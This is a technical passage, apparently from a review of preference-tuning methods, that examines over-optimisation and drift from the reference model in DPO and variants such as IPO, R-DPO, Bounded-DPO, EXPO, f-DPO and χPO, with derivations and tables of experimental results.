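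With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between single runs could easily be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that the hump recurs across losses, model sizes and values of β. DPO and SLiC also showed a similar pattern in a smaller check with Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness.

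Model size had a large effect on over-optimisation. At the same values of β, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger models, performed worse and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that policy size hardly mattered, which seems to conflict with this result. But in DPO the policy also supplies the implicit reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and larger reward models reduced over-optimisation in the earlier experiments.

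IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO for the same β and was less prone to over-optimisation, as expected from a loss with a finite target. At 6.9 billion parameters, IPO showed little or no over-optimisation. SLiC performed much like DPO, even though its loss also stops rewarding a larger margin once z reaches 1, so a finite stopping point for each pair is not enough by itself to prevent over-optimisation.

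Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the PPO formula to their data, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, close to the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the data support a win rate that rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't determine the curve's exact shape.

The implicit reward is the nearest thing to a proxy in DPO, and Rafailov and colleagues suggest how its errors could affect the policy. In their interpretation, the policy's score for each possible next token is an estimate of future reward. The value of a partial response combines these estimates across the whole vocabulary, including tokens that never follow it in the data. When β is small, the largest estimate dominates, so one overrated token can make a poor continuation appear valuable. The result therefore depends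 on estimates for unseen text, even though the training set is fixed. The experiments are consistent with this account but do not test it directly.

### Loss and accuracy do not reveal the peak

A developer could stop training at the peak if a measurement that took little compute identified it. Two candidates are the loss and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between accuracy and win rate. For IPO, they found a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The loss predicted win rate no better.

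Loss on held-out data does not reliably identify the best checkpoint. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on held-out pairs and the win rate through several epochs of DPO. The checkpoint with the lowest loss was not the one with the highest win rate, and higher losses often went with better responses. The two can differ because the loss measures how the model ranks two given responses, while the win rate depends on the responses the model generates.

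Losses are also not comparable across values of β, as explained earlier. Kruzhilov therefore proposes dividing the DPO loss by β and subtracting a constant, which gives

log[ (1 + e^(-β × margin)) / 2 ] / β.

For any fixed positive β, this has the same minimisers as the DPO loss. Its value follows the margin more directly, so drift is easier to notice because runs that have moved different distances from the reference model produce visibly different curves. However, a larger margin does not imply better responses. To find where response quality peaks, a developer still has to generate responses at several checkpoints and judge them, which adds back some of the work that DPO saves compared with RLHF.

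### Length as one direction of drift

KL does not show in which direction a model has moved. One direction is easy to observe, because DPO models tend to write longer responses. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, studied this with Pythia 2.8B on two datasets in which the chosen responses are only slightly longer than the rejected ones:

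| Dataset | Average chosen length | Average rejected length |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH dialogues | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens |
| Reddit summaries | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens |

After DPO, the models' answers were about twice as long on average as those in the data. Smaller values of β produced longer answers.

Park and colleagues traced the effect to the implicit reward. This reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of its variance on the models' own responses. The bias therefore appeared mainly on text unlike the training data.

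Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis across model sizes and checkpoints. Length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in models with a smaller KL budget. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features of the data. If so, length is one of the first directions in which a model drifts.

To counter it, Park and colleagues developed R-DPO, which puts a price on each token. They start from the RLHF objective but replace the reward r(y) with r(y) - α|y|, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response and α is the price. The same algebra as for DPO then gives

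r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z + α|y|.

The term with Z cancels as before, but the length term remains. The loss becomes

loss = -log σ( β × relative margin + α(|chosen| - |rejected|) ).

At the start of training, the relative margin is zero. With α = 0.01, one of the values they used, the σ factor in the gradient is then σ(-0.5) = 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. In DPO, the factor is 0.5 in both cases. Pairs in which the longer response was chosen therefore have less influence, because the length term accounts for part of the preference.

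On the HH dialogues at β = 0.1, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first 10% of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Over the rest of the two epochs, KL and length kept increasing but the win rate did not improve. R-DPO improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than DPO, at less than 40% of the KL and with answers about half as long.

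GPT-4 judged the answers in these tests and tends to favour long ones, which probably inflated DPO's early gains. This bias cannot explain why the gains stopped, because the answers kept getting longer, which would have pushed the win rate up.

R-DPO's length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in every setting, which suggests that length is not the main cause. Rafailov and colleagues tested the penalty on Reddit summaries with the 2.8-billion-parameter model, which over-optimised both with and without it. R-DPO had higher win rates after correction for length, but at low KL it did worse than ordinary DPO. The penalty changed how much quality the model gained for a given KL but did not prevent the later decline, and they think it might even make over-optimisation worse.

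Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, found the same with Llama-3.2-3B. At β = 0.01, the version with a length penalty also peaked early and then declined. Their results on HH depended heavily on the judge:

| Win rate against chosen responses | DPO | DPO with length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by a reward model | 81.8% | 83.9% |
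| Judged by GPT-4 | 71.1% | 58.0% |

The GPT-4 result is the opposite of what Park and colleagues found on the same dataset, where the penalty slightly raised the win rate. Differences in the base model, the strength of the penalty or the instructions to the judge could each explain this.

A length penalty does not limit over-optimisation in general. In the loss, it changes the reward that the policy optimises but does not tie the policy more closely to the reference, and the implicit reward can be wrong about much besides length. In experiments by Park and colleagues, R-DPO models with a small β wrote answers about as short as those of DPO models at β = 0.5, yet their KL was significantly higher. Their win rates were also higher, by close to 20% on HH and 15% on the summaries, so some of the extra movement away from the reference was useful.

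*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes LD-DPO, a later length correction that changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood so that length has less influence. LD-DPO shortened outputs by 10–40% while improving performance, but shorter outputs alone do not show that a model has stayed near its reference.

### Newer and larger models

The 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues have several limitations. The Pythia models they used date from 2023 and had at most 6.9 billion parameters. Nearly all the evidence came from one task with short outputs, and a language model judged the quality. The experiments also cannot isolate the effect of distance from the reference model, because runs with a high KL also had a smaller β or more training. The hump therefore shows that quality fell in runs that drifted far, but not that the drift caused the fall.

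Nguyen and colleagues addressed part of the doubt about the judge by returning to the older design, in which a gold reward model both labels the training pairs and judges the results. A mismatch between the annotators' preferences and the judge's therefore cannot explain a decline. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries for two epochs. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data, then fell as KL increased. Adding an SFT term to the loss did not prevent this. Among the existing remedies they tested, only χPO, which combines the KL penalty with a second divergence, avoided the decline.

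Barla and colleagues tested a broader task and larger models. They trained on UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many different models, and measured win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The base models included Yi-34B and versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B. They report that DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then dropped significantly for every base model. The results confirm the rise and fall, but they don't show the KL at which the decline begins, because the paper plots win rate against epochs.

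*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) adds indirect evidence from four epochs of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries. A variant called SquaredPO, designed to resist over-optimisation, had a statistically significant advantage over DPO from the second epoch onwards.

The peak came after a fraction of an epoch in some studies and after several epochs in others. One possible reason is that both 2026 studies used LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In the experiments of Barla and colleagues, these matrices increased the number of parameters by only about 0.5–1.5%. Rafailov and colleagues built on the original DPO code, which Park and colleagues used to update all the weights. The studies also differ in data, base models and training settings, so none isolates the cause,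 and a safe number of epochs in one set-up may be far too many in another.

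## Can a bounded target or an extra loss term limit drift?

The DPO loss keeps falling as the relative margin grows, so each preference pair keeps pushing the model away from the reference. Some variants set a finite target for the margin. Others add a loss term to constrain quantities that the margin doesn't determine, such as the probability of the chosen response.

### Logistic, hinge and squared losses

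With m for the relative margin, the DPO, SLiC and IPO losses at β = 0.1 are

DPO (logistic): -log σ(0.1m)

SLiC (hinge): max(0, 1 - 0.1m)

IPO (squared): (0.1m - 0.5)².

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the margin up, measured as the slope of the loss with its sign reversed. A negative value means that training lowers the margin.

| Relative margin | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
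| 0 | 0.050 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.018 | 0 | -0.2 |
| 30 | 0.005 | 0 | -0.5 |

The hinge loss has zero gradient once the margin reaches 10, but updates on other pairs can still increase the margin. The squared loss pushes any margin above 5 back down, and does so more strongly the larger the margin is.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues derived the squared loss from a general objective, which maximises the average of Ψ(p) minus a KL penalty. Here p is the probability that the policy's response beats an opponent's, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. RLHF and DPO correspond to the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 - p)). Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 then adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31, and Ψ(p) grows without limit as p approaches 1. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is the win rate itself, and the rewards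 of any two responses differ by at most 1.

The algebra used for DPO now gives an optimal margin equal to the difference in win rates divided by β. To learn this from single comparisons, IPO fits the margin to 1/β when the first response won and to 0 when it lost. Each pair counts in both orders, so its loss is

(m - 1/β)² + (-m)² = 2(m - 1/(2β))² + a constant.

The target is therefore 1/(2β), which is 5 at β = 0.1 and 0.5 at β = 1. If the reference model gives responses A and B equal probability and annotators always prefer A, B has a probability of 0.7% at the IPO optimum with β = 0.1 and 38% with β = 1. DPO's optimum gives B zero probability at any β. If annotators prefer A only 80% of the time, the optimal margin at β = 0.1 is 3 for IPO and about 14 for DPO.

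### Different scales for β

The same β can give a different loss scale or target margin in different papers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, puts β inside the square and sets the target at 1/2, as in the formula above. The target margin is still 1/(2β), but the loss is β² times as large as in the form (m - 1/(2β))², so a learning rate or the weight of an extra term cannot be reused unchanged between the two forms. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used (z - 1)², with z = βm, which gives a target margin of 1/β, or 10 at β = 0.1.

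Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, add that implementations often divide log-probabilities by response length without documenting it. A target of 5 for each token would allow far more drift than a target of 5 for the whole response. Their tests on open-ended instructions used the best β values from earlier work, 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. The same β therefore does not limit drift equally in the two methods.

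### What a fixed margin leaves free

IPO sets the same target for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* points out that this strengthens the learning signal on pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it on pairs with a large difference. The target can also be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a policy can reach zero IPO loss and still rank a pair wrongly. For example, if the reference favours the rejected response by 8 in log-probability and the target is 5, the policy at zero loss still favours it by 3, making it about 20 times as likely as the preferred response.

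A more serious problem for limiting drift is that the target constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) credits the squared loss with keeping the policy's probability ratios near the reference's. But *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) objects that this does not keep each response's probability near its reference value. For example, log-ratios of -20 and -25 meet a target of 5 exactly, even though both responses have become far less likely than under the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that their loss has a single minimum when the compared responses include everything the reference can produce, but no text dataset comes close to that. IPO therefore tends to give lower measured KL in training but does not guarantee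 it.

The original SLiC method for human feedback included a second term for this purpose. Its loss, as the survey by Liu and colleagues gives it, is

max(0, δ - absolute margin) - λ log π(y*),

where δ is the target margin and y* is either a response from the SFT data or the best-ranked of several samples from the SFT model. The hinge uses the absolute margin, so a pair that the SFT model already separates by δ contributes nothing to it. *SLiC-HF* (2023) presents the second term as a way to stay close to the SFT model, much like a KL penalty. If y* were a random sample from that model, the average of -log π(y*) would equal the forward KL divergence plus a constant. Choosing the best-ranked sample instead pulls the policy towards better responses, which is not quite the same as keeping it in place. The comparison by Rafailov and colleagues used the hinge without this term, so it did not test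 the full method.

### Protecting the chosen response

Several losses respond to likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability although the margin grows. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, subtracts a penalty inside the logistic function:

loss = -log σ( β × relative margin - λ × max(0, -implicit reward of the chosen response) ).

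The penalty is zero while the trained model gives the chosen response at least as much probability as the reference model does. Below that level, it grows in proportion to the fall in log-probability. This sets a soft floor on the chosen response's probability but does not limit how far the rejected response's probability can fall.

Cal-DPO (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) gives each response's log-ratio a fixed target by adding two squared terms to a logistic loss. One term pulls the chosen log-ratio towards 1/(2β), and the other pulls the rejected log-ratio towards -1/(2β). *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes losses that move the likelihoods in a direction chosen to suit the data. APO-zero minimises σ(rejected implicit reward) - σ(chosen implicit reward), which raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected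 one relative to the reference. APO-down lowers both and widens the gap between them. It suits data in which even the chosen response is worse than what the model would already write, so the chosen likelihood is meant to fall. Neither version has a finite target, although the gradient shrinks as the implicit rewards become large in magnitude.

Bounded-DPO limits the influence of the rejected response. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, replace the policy's probability for it with a mixture of λ parts policy and 1 - λ parts reference. The rejected log-ratio becomes

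log( λ × π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected) + 1 - λ ),

which cannot fall below log(1 - λ), or -0.69 at λ = 0.5. Suppressing the rejected response can therefore add at most 0.69 to the margin, and any further gain has to come from the chosen one.

The earlier pair of policies with a relative margin of 10, one with log-ratios of 5 and -5 and the other with -20 and -30, shows which losses detect a shared fall in probability. At β = 0.1 the losses are:

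| Loss | Log-ratios 5 and -5 | Log-ratios -20 and -30 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| IPO, as (m - 5)² | 25 | 25 |
| DPO-Positive, λ = 5 | 0.31 | 9.0 |
| Cal-DPO | 0.00005 | 1,250 |
| APO-zero | -0.24 | -0.07 |
| Bounded-DPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.45 | 2.07 |

The losses have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. The DPO and IPO losses are the same for both policies, while the other four are higher for the second.

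Keeping a chosen response's probability from falling is still a much weaker constraint than a KL penalty. A single long response has a tiny share of the total probability, so this does almost nothing directly to constrain the rest. Any effect on other responses must come through shared parameters, and its size can only be determined by measurement.

### Adding a next-token loss

The most familiar protective term is an SFT loss on the chosen responses, added to the DPO loss with weight α. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, argue that it guards against over-optimisation. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the data, because preference data leave the rewards of many responses uncertain. They score a policy by its average reward minus both the KL penalty and the average reward of a baseline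 policy.

For any reward function r, let π be its optimal policy. Substituting r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z gives

π's average reward - KL penalty = β log Z

baseline's average reward = β × (average of log(π/π_ref) over the baseline's responses) + β log Z.

The terms with Z cancel in the subtraction, so π's score is -β times the average log-ratio on the baseline's responses. The least favourable reward function minimises this score together with the preference loss, which is equivalent to minimising the DPO loss plus a multiple of -log π on the baseline's responses. When the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, the extra term is exactly the next-token loss. Intuitively, the method does not treat unfamiliar responses as good without evidence. The resulting guarantee still requires that the data cover a good policy and that swapping the order of the two optimisations does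 not change the answer.

Cho and colleagues see a risk that the SFT term will dominate training. In the gradient, the chosen response's log-probability has the coefficient β · σ(-β × margin) + α. At β = 0.1 and α = 1, which they describe as common settings, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and shrinks, while the SFT part stays at 1. Training then increasingly resembles plain SFT on the chosen responses, which does not constrain the policy to stay near the reference. In a two-response illustration, α = 0.01 and 0.1 did not fix DPO's problem, α = 1 did, and α = 10 moved the policy far from the reference.

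They then measured KL divergence from the reference in a deliberately extreme test, training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, while DPO with an added SFT term (α = 1) pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1. Both methods moved the model far from the reference. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses modestly and kept the model close to the reference. In a smaller test with four possible responses per prompt, however, DPO-Positive sometimes shifted probability to responses outside the data.

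These results do not refute the argument of Liu, Lu and colleagues, because the strength of the term matters and the test repeated a tiny dataset many times. But an SFT term also failed to prevent over-optimisation at β = 0.01 in the more ordinary two-epoch runs by Nguyen and colleagues. The term worked most clearly in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where it stopped probability from moving to harmful responses. Preventing drift in one bad direction does not necessarily reduce the total distance from the reference model.

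In normal training, Cho and colleagues found modest gains from Bounded-DPO. They tested instruction following on IFEval, a benchmark with automatically checkable instructions, and mathematics on GSM8K:

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
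| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO beat DPO at every mixture weight tested and did best at λ = 0.5. Each configuration was run once, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

Bounded-DPO's theoretical guarantee is weaker than its measured KL might suggest. If the loss never rises during training on a single pair, the chosen response keeps at least 1 - λ times its reference probability. But the loss has no finite target, and its minimum for a single pair gives the chosen response a probability of 1. If the reference gave that response a log-probability of -50, the KL divergence for that prompt would be 50. The method stayed near its reference because of how training proceeded, even though the loss's optimum is far from it.

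### A ceiling on the margin

A more direct way to stop the margin from growing is to cut off the loss. *The Alignment Paradox*, a study of confident factual errors, does this with BDM-DPO (bounded dynamic margin DPO):

loss = -log σ( min(β × relative margin, M) ).

M is a ceiling that depends on the reference's entropy at the first token, which measures how evenly the reference spreads probability over the possible tokens. The formula is M = M₀ · exp(-γ × entropy / log(vocabulary size)). With the main settings of M₀ = 3.8 and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 when the reference is certain and 1.4 when every token is equally likely. Once a pair reaches its ceiling, its gradient is zero, so, as with the hinge, it stops adding to drift but does not reverse it.

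The difference appeared in long training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B for ten epochs and asked it 22,267 factual questions, counting wrong answers to which the model gave an average token probability of at least 0.95:

| Epoch | DPO accuracy | BDM-DPO accuracy | DPO confident errors | BDM-DPO confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 47.6% | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 47.5% | 1,890 | 1,612 |
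| 8 | 43.8% | 47.6% | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 47.6% | 2,137 | 1,480 |

After ten epochs, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, had fallen from 62.7% to 61.8% with DPO and was unchanged with BDM-DPO. In a shorter experiment with Qwen3-8B, confidence did not grow out of control under DPO, and the ceiling made little difference.

The ablations support having a ceiling more than making it depend on entropy. On 2,000 questions, DPO produced 153 confident errors, a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions of the entropy-dependent ceiling each produced between 138 and 143. A small difference is expected, because dividing entropy by the logarithm of the vocabulary size makes the adjustment small. With a vocabulary of 33,000 tokens and an entropy of 0.9, about the average for this model on the factual questions, the ceiling falls only from 3.8 to about 3.5.

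For a single epoch, raising β worked almost as well. DPO made 1,701 confident errors at β = 0.05 and 1,595 at β = 0.2, while BDM-DPO made 1,599 and 1,593. The ceiling made the result less sensitive to β, but the formula does not guarantee this, because the ceiling applies to β times the margin and a smaller β therefore permits a larger margin. The experiments show that the ceiling limited confident errors, but they measured confidence and accuracy rather than KL, so they do not show how far the whole distribution moved.

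### Penalising distance explicitly

Hu and colleagues argue that the earlier objection that DPO's regularisation is too uniform applies to every loss that depends only on the relative margin. Suppose that for each of two prompts, annotators prefer response A to response B 75% of the time. The reference already produces A three times as often as B for the first prompt, and produces them equally often for the second. DPO's optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of A by 3 in both cases, so the policy matches the annotators at 3 to 1 on the second prompt but overshoots to 9 to 1 on the first. IPO has the same limitation, because its margin also starts at zero however good the reference is.

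The overshoot is a fault only if the policy should reproduce the proportions of human preference. RLHF aims for higher reward and would count the shift as an improvement. Hu and colleagues prefer to match the proportions because this preserves variety, and they propose two losses under the name EXPO. The first is

-log σ(absolute margin) + λ × KL(π_ref ‖ π).

The preference term is smallest when the policy's odds match the annotators'. The second term directly penalises the policy's forward KL divergence from the reference. It is estimated on responses sampled from the reference, so training needs no new samples from the policy and can use prompts without preference labels. It also covers responses outside the pairs. In the earlier example with two contradictory pairs, the policy that gave the unjudged response 98% of the time had the same DPO loss as the reference, but its forward KL divergence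 is 1.98. However, like any forward KL penalty, this term does little to discourage new responses as long as the policy still gives the reference's responses.

The second EXPO loss resembles IPO. It takes the policy's probability of giving the chosen response, counting only the two responses in the pair, and fits it to

λ × (the same probability under the reference) + 1 - λ.

If the reference gives both responses equally often and λ = 0.2, the target is 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. Over many labels, the target becomes a weighted average of the reference's preference and the annotators', so it equals the reference's preference where the two already agree. This version has a finite target but no KL term, and it constrains only the two responses in each pair.

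In tests with three possible responses and a very small λ, EXPO recovered the true preference proportions of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, while DPO and IPO put nearly all the probability on the best response. Hu and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.3% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 14.6% | 16.7% |
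| IPO | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| EXPO, second loss | 14.6% | 20.3% |

EXPO's advantage over DPO appears only after correcting for length. The version tested was the one without a KL term, so the result is not evidence for explicit distance penalties. On Anthropic's HH dialogues, both versions of EXPO produced somewhat more varied responses than DPO. For example, the share of distinct two-word sequences was 0.35 for the first loss and 0.33 for the second, against 0.29 for DPO. Greater variety is consistent with less drift, but Hu and colleagues did not report KL for these models.

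### Limits on harm

Safety-constrained variants limit harm rather than distance from the reference. A model that refuses every request could meet such a limit while being very far from its reference, and staying identical to a harmful reference would break it. SACPO, from Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), trains a model for helpfulness, then trains it for safety with the helpful model as the new reference. SafeDPO, from Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025), reorders pairs so that a safe response always beats an unsafe one and adds an offset that widens the margin between them. Both keep the usual log-ratios, so they control distance as loosely as DPO does. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends the approach to IPO's squared loss, using separate preference labels for reward and for cost. Its adjustable multiplier λ trades reward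 against harm, while β controls movement from the reference.

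## What changes when another divergence replaces reverse KL?

The logarithm in DPO's log-ratios comes from the KL penalty in the original objective, and using a different divergence replaces it with a different function. In *Beyond Reverse KL*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) worked out which divergences allow this substitution and named the resulting family of losses f-DPO.

### From a divergence to a loss

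Let u = π(y)/π_ref(y) be a response's probability ratio and log u its log-ratio. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over the reference model's responses, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Reverse KL uses f(u) = u log u, and forward KL uses f(u) = -log u.

The objective is now the average reward minus β times the f-divergence. Adding a little probability to a response y gains r(y) and costs β f'(u), where f' is the derivative of f. At the optimum, shifting probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so r(y) - β f'(u) must be the same for every response with positive probability. This gives

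r(y) = β f'(u) + a constant for the prompt.

As in DPO's derivation, the constant cancels, and the loss becomes

loss = -log σ( β f'(u of the chosen response) - β f'(u of the rejected response) ).

The argument fails if the optimal policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero, because that probability cannot be lowered further. Wang and colleagues therefore require that f' has no finite value at u = 0. This condition excludes the χ² (chi-squared) divergence and total variation. It allows Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both models with their average, and α-divergences with α between 0 and 1, which range from reverse KL to forward KL.

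| Divergence | f'(u) | Limit as u grows |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL (DPO) | log u + 1 | none |
| Jensen-Shannon | log(2u/(1 + u)) | log 2 |
| α-divergence | (1 - u^(-α))/α | 1/α |
| Forward KL | -1/u | 0 |

Two small cases show what these functions permit. Both have two possible responses, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1. In the first, the reference model produces the two responses equally often. In the second, it produces the better response only 0.01% of the time.

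| Divergence | First case: optimal probability of the worse response | Second case: optimal probability of the better response |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.005% | 69% |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.002% | over 99.9% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 1.5% | 96% |
| Forward KL | 4.8% | 90% |

Reverse KL nearly eliminates the worse response in the first case, while forward KL leaves it some probability. This is why researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". But forward KL also lets the policy give a response that is very rare under the reference 90% of the time, as long as the common one keeps some probability. A policy can therefore spread probability over more responses without staying near the reference. The same β also restrains the policy by different amounts under different divergences. Jensen-Shannon divergence in this form cannot exceed 1.39, so at β = 0.1 the penalty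 is at most 0.14, too little to offset a reward gap of 1.

### The measured trade-off

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues with each divergence and sampled 25 responses to every test prompt. Accuracy is measured on the preference data. Self-BLEU measures overlap between responses, so a lower value means more variety.

| Divergence | Accuracy | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct two-word sequences |
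|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 12.25 | 0.880 | 0.151 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 66.8% | 12.31 | 0.878 | 0.159 |
| α = 0.3 | 59.8% | 12.85 | 0.849 | 0.199 |
| α = 0.5 | 61.7% | 12.90 | 0.841 | 0.206 |
| α = 0.7 | 57.4% | 12.98 | 0.839 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 13.01 | 0.834 | 0.210 |

More variety came with much lower accuracy. Random guessing would score 50%, so the forward KL model had learned little about the preferences, which may explain some of its variety. The table has one run per divergence. A fairer test would vary β for each one and compare models with equal accuracy.

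Accuracy is also a weak indicator of the quality of generated text, as in the earlier experiments on over-optimisation. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 judges answers to open-ended questions, the Jensen-Shannon model beat the reverse KL model, even though the Jensen-Shannon model was slightly less accurate. It also beat the α-divergence models, which did slightly better than forward KL. Jensen-Shannon divergence thus looks like a reasonable alternative to reverse KL, although its gain in variety was small.

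In a separate test on film reviews with GPT-2-large, f-DPO achieved more reward than PPO at the same divergence. Wang and colleagues also prove that a small divergence between two models limits the difference in their calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For KL, the limit is 2√(2 × KL). It reaches 1, the largest possible error, at a KL of only 0.125, so it doesn't constrain models that have drifted further.

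### χPO and the cost of rare responses

None of the divergences in the table strongly penalises the policy for making a rare response common. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this weak penalty is the main cause of over-optimisation, because a learned reward is least reliable on rare responses.

Suppose the learned reward has an average squared error of ε² over the reference model's responses. All of that error could fall on one response that the reference gives 1% of the time. The squared error on that response would then be 100ε², so the error would be 10ε. A policy that always gave this response would face that full error, and its reverse KL from the reference would be log 100, or about 4.6. If the response were 100 times rarer, the possible error would grow tenfold to 100ε, but the KL would only double to about 9.2.

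The χ² divergence grows with the error. It is half the average of (u - 1)² over the reference's responses, which comes to 49.5 for the 1% response. The square root of 1 + 2 × 49.5 is 10, which is the factor by which the error grew. Huang and colleagues prove a general bound of this kind, so a χ² term penalises the policy for the uncertainty in its reward.

χ² alone fails the condition for f-DPO, so they add KL to it, with f(u) = (u - 1)²/2 + u log u. The derivative is u + log u. Their method, χPO, uses

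loss = -log σ( clip( β [u + log u for the chosen response] - β [u + log u for the rejected response] ) ),

where the clip keeps the value between -2R and 2R, and R is the largest possible reward. The KL part keeps every probability above zero, and the χ² part restrains large increases.

If a response's reward divided by β is 10 and we ignore the normalising constant, reverse KL gives log u = 10, so the optimal policy makes the response about 22,000 times as likely as the reference does. χPO gives u + log u = 10, so u ≈ 7.9. When reward divided by β is 20, the ratios are about 485 million under reverse KL and 17 under χPO. In the second case above, χPO raises the rare response's probability from 0.01% to only 0.09%, compared with 69% under reverse KL. The smaller increase is a drawback there, because the rare response really was better.

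χPO's added restraint applies only to increases in a response's probability. When u is small, u + log u is almost the same as log u, so χPO limits decreases hardly more than DPO does. At β = 0.05, DPO needs the chosen response's log-ratio to exceed the rejected one's by 44 to reach a modelled preference probability of 0.9. χPO reaches the same probability if the chosen log-ratio rises to 3.7 while the rejected one stays at zero. If the chosen log-ratio stays at zero, the rejected one must fall to about -43.

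### A wrong guess about an unseen response

Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. With their setting n = 10, the reference gives a safe response 50% of the time, a good and a bad one 5% each, and a poor one 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for the safe response, 1 for the good one and 0 for the other two. The learner considers only two reward functions: the true one and one that swaps the good and bad responses. If neither of these appears in the data, nothing distinguishes the two functions, and the learner may pick the wrong one. At β = 0.1, the resulting policies are:

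| | Safe response | Bad response | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 5% | 0.30 |
| DPO | 6% | 94% | 0.03 |
| χPO | 72% | 26% | 0.36 |

Both methods use the same wrong reward function, but χPO still improves on the reference. The example also shows likelihood displacement, since DPO sharply lowers the probability of the safe response even though that response has a higher reward than the poor one in the data. A larger β would help DPO here, with an average reward of 0.33 at β = 0.5. Huang and colleagues give a more complex example where no β works well for DPO, because any value large enough to prevent over-optimisation keeps the policy too close to the reference.

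### What the guarantee requires

Their main theorem compares the trained policy with any other policy π* and bounds how much more reward π* can earn. With a suitable β, the gap is at most of the order of

V · e^(2R) · √( C · log(N/δ) / n ).

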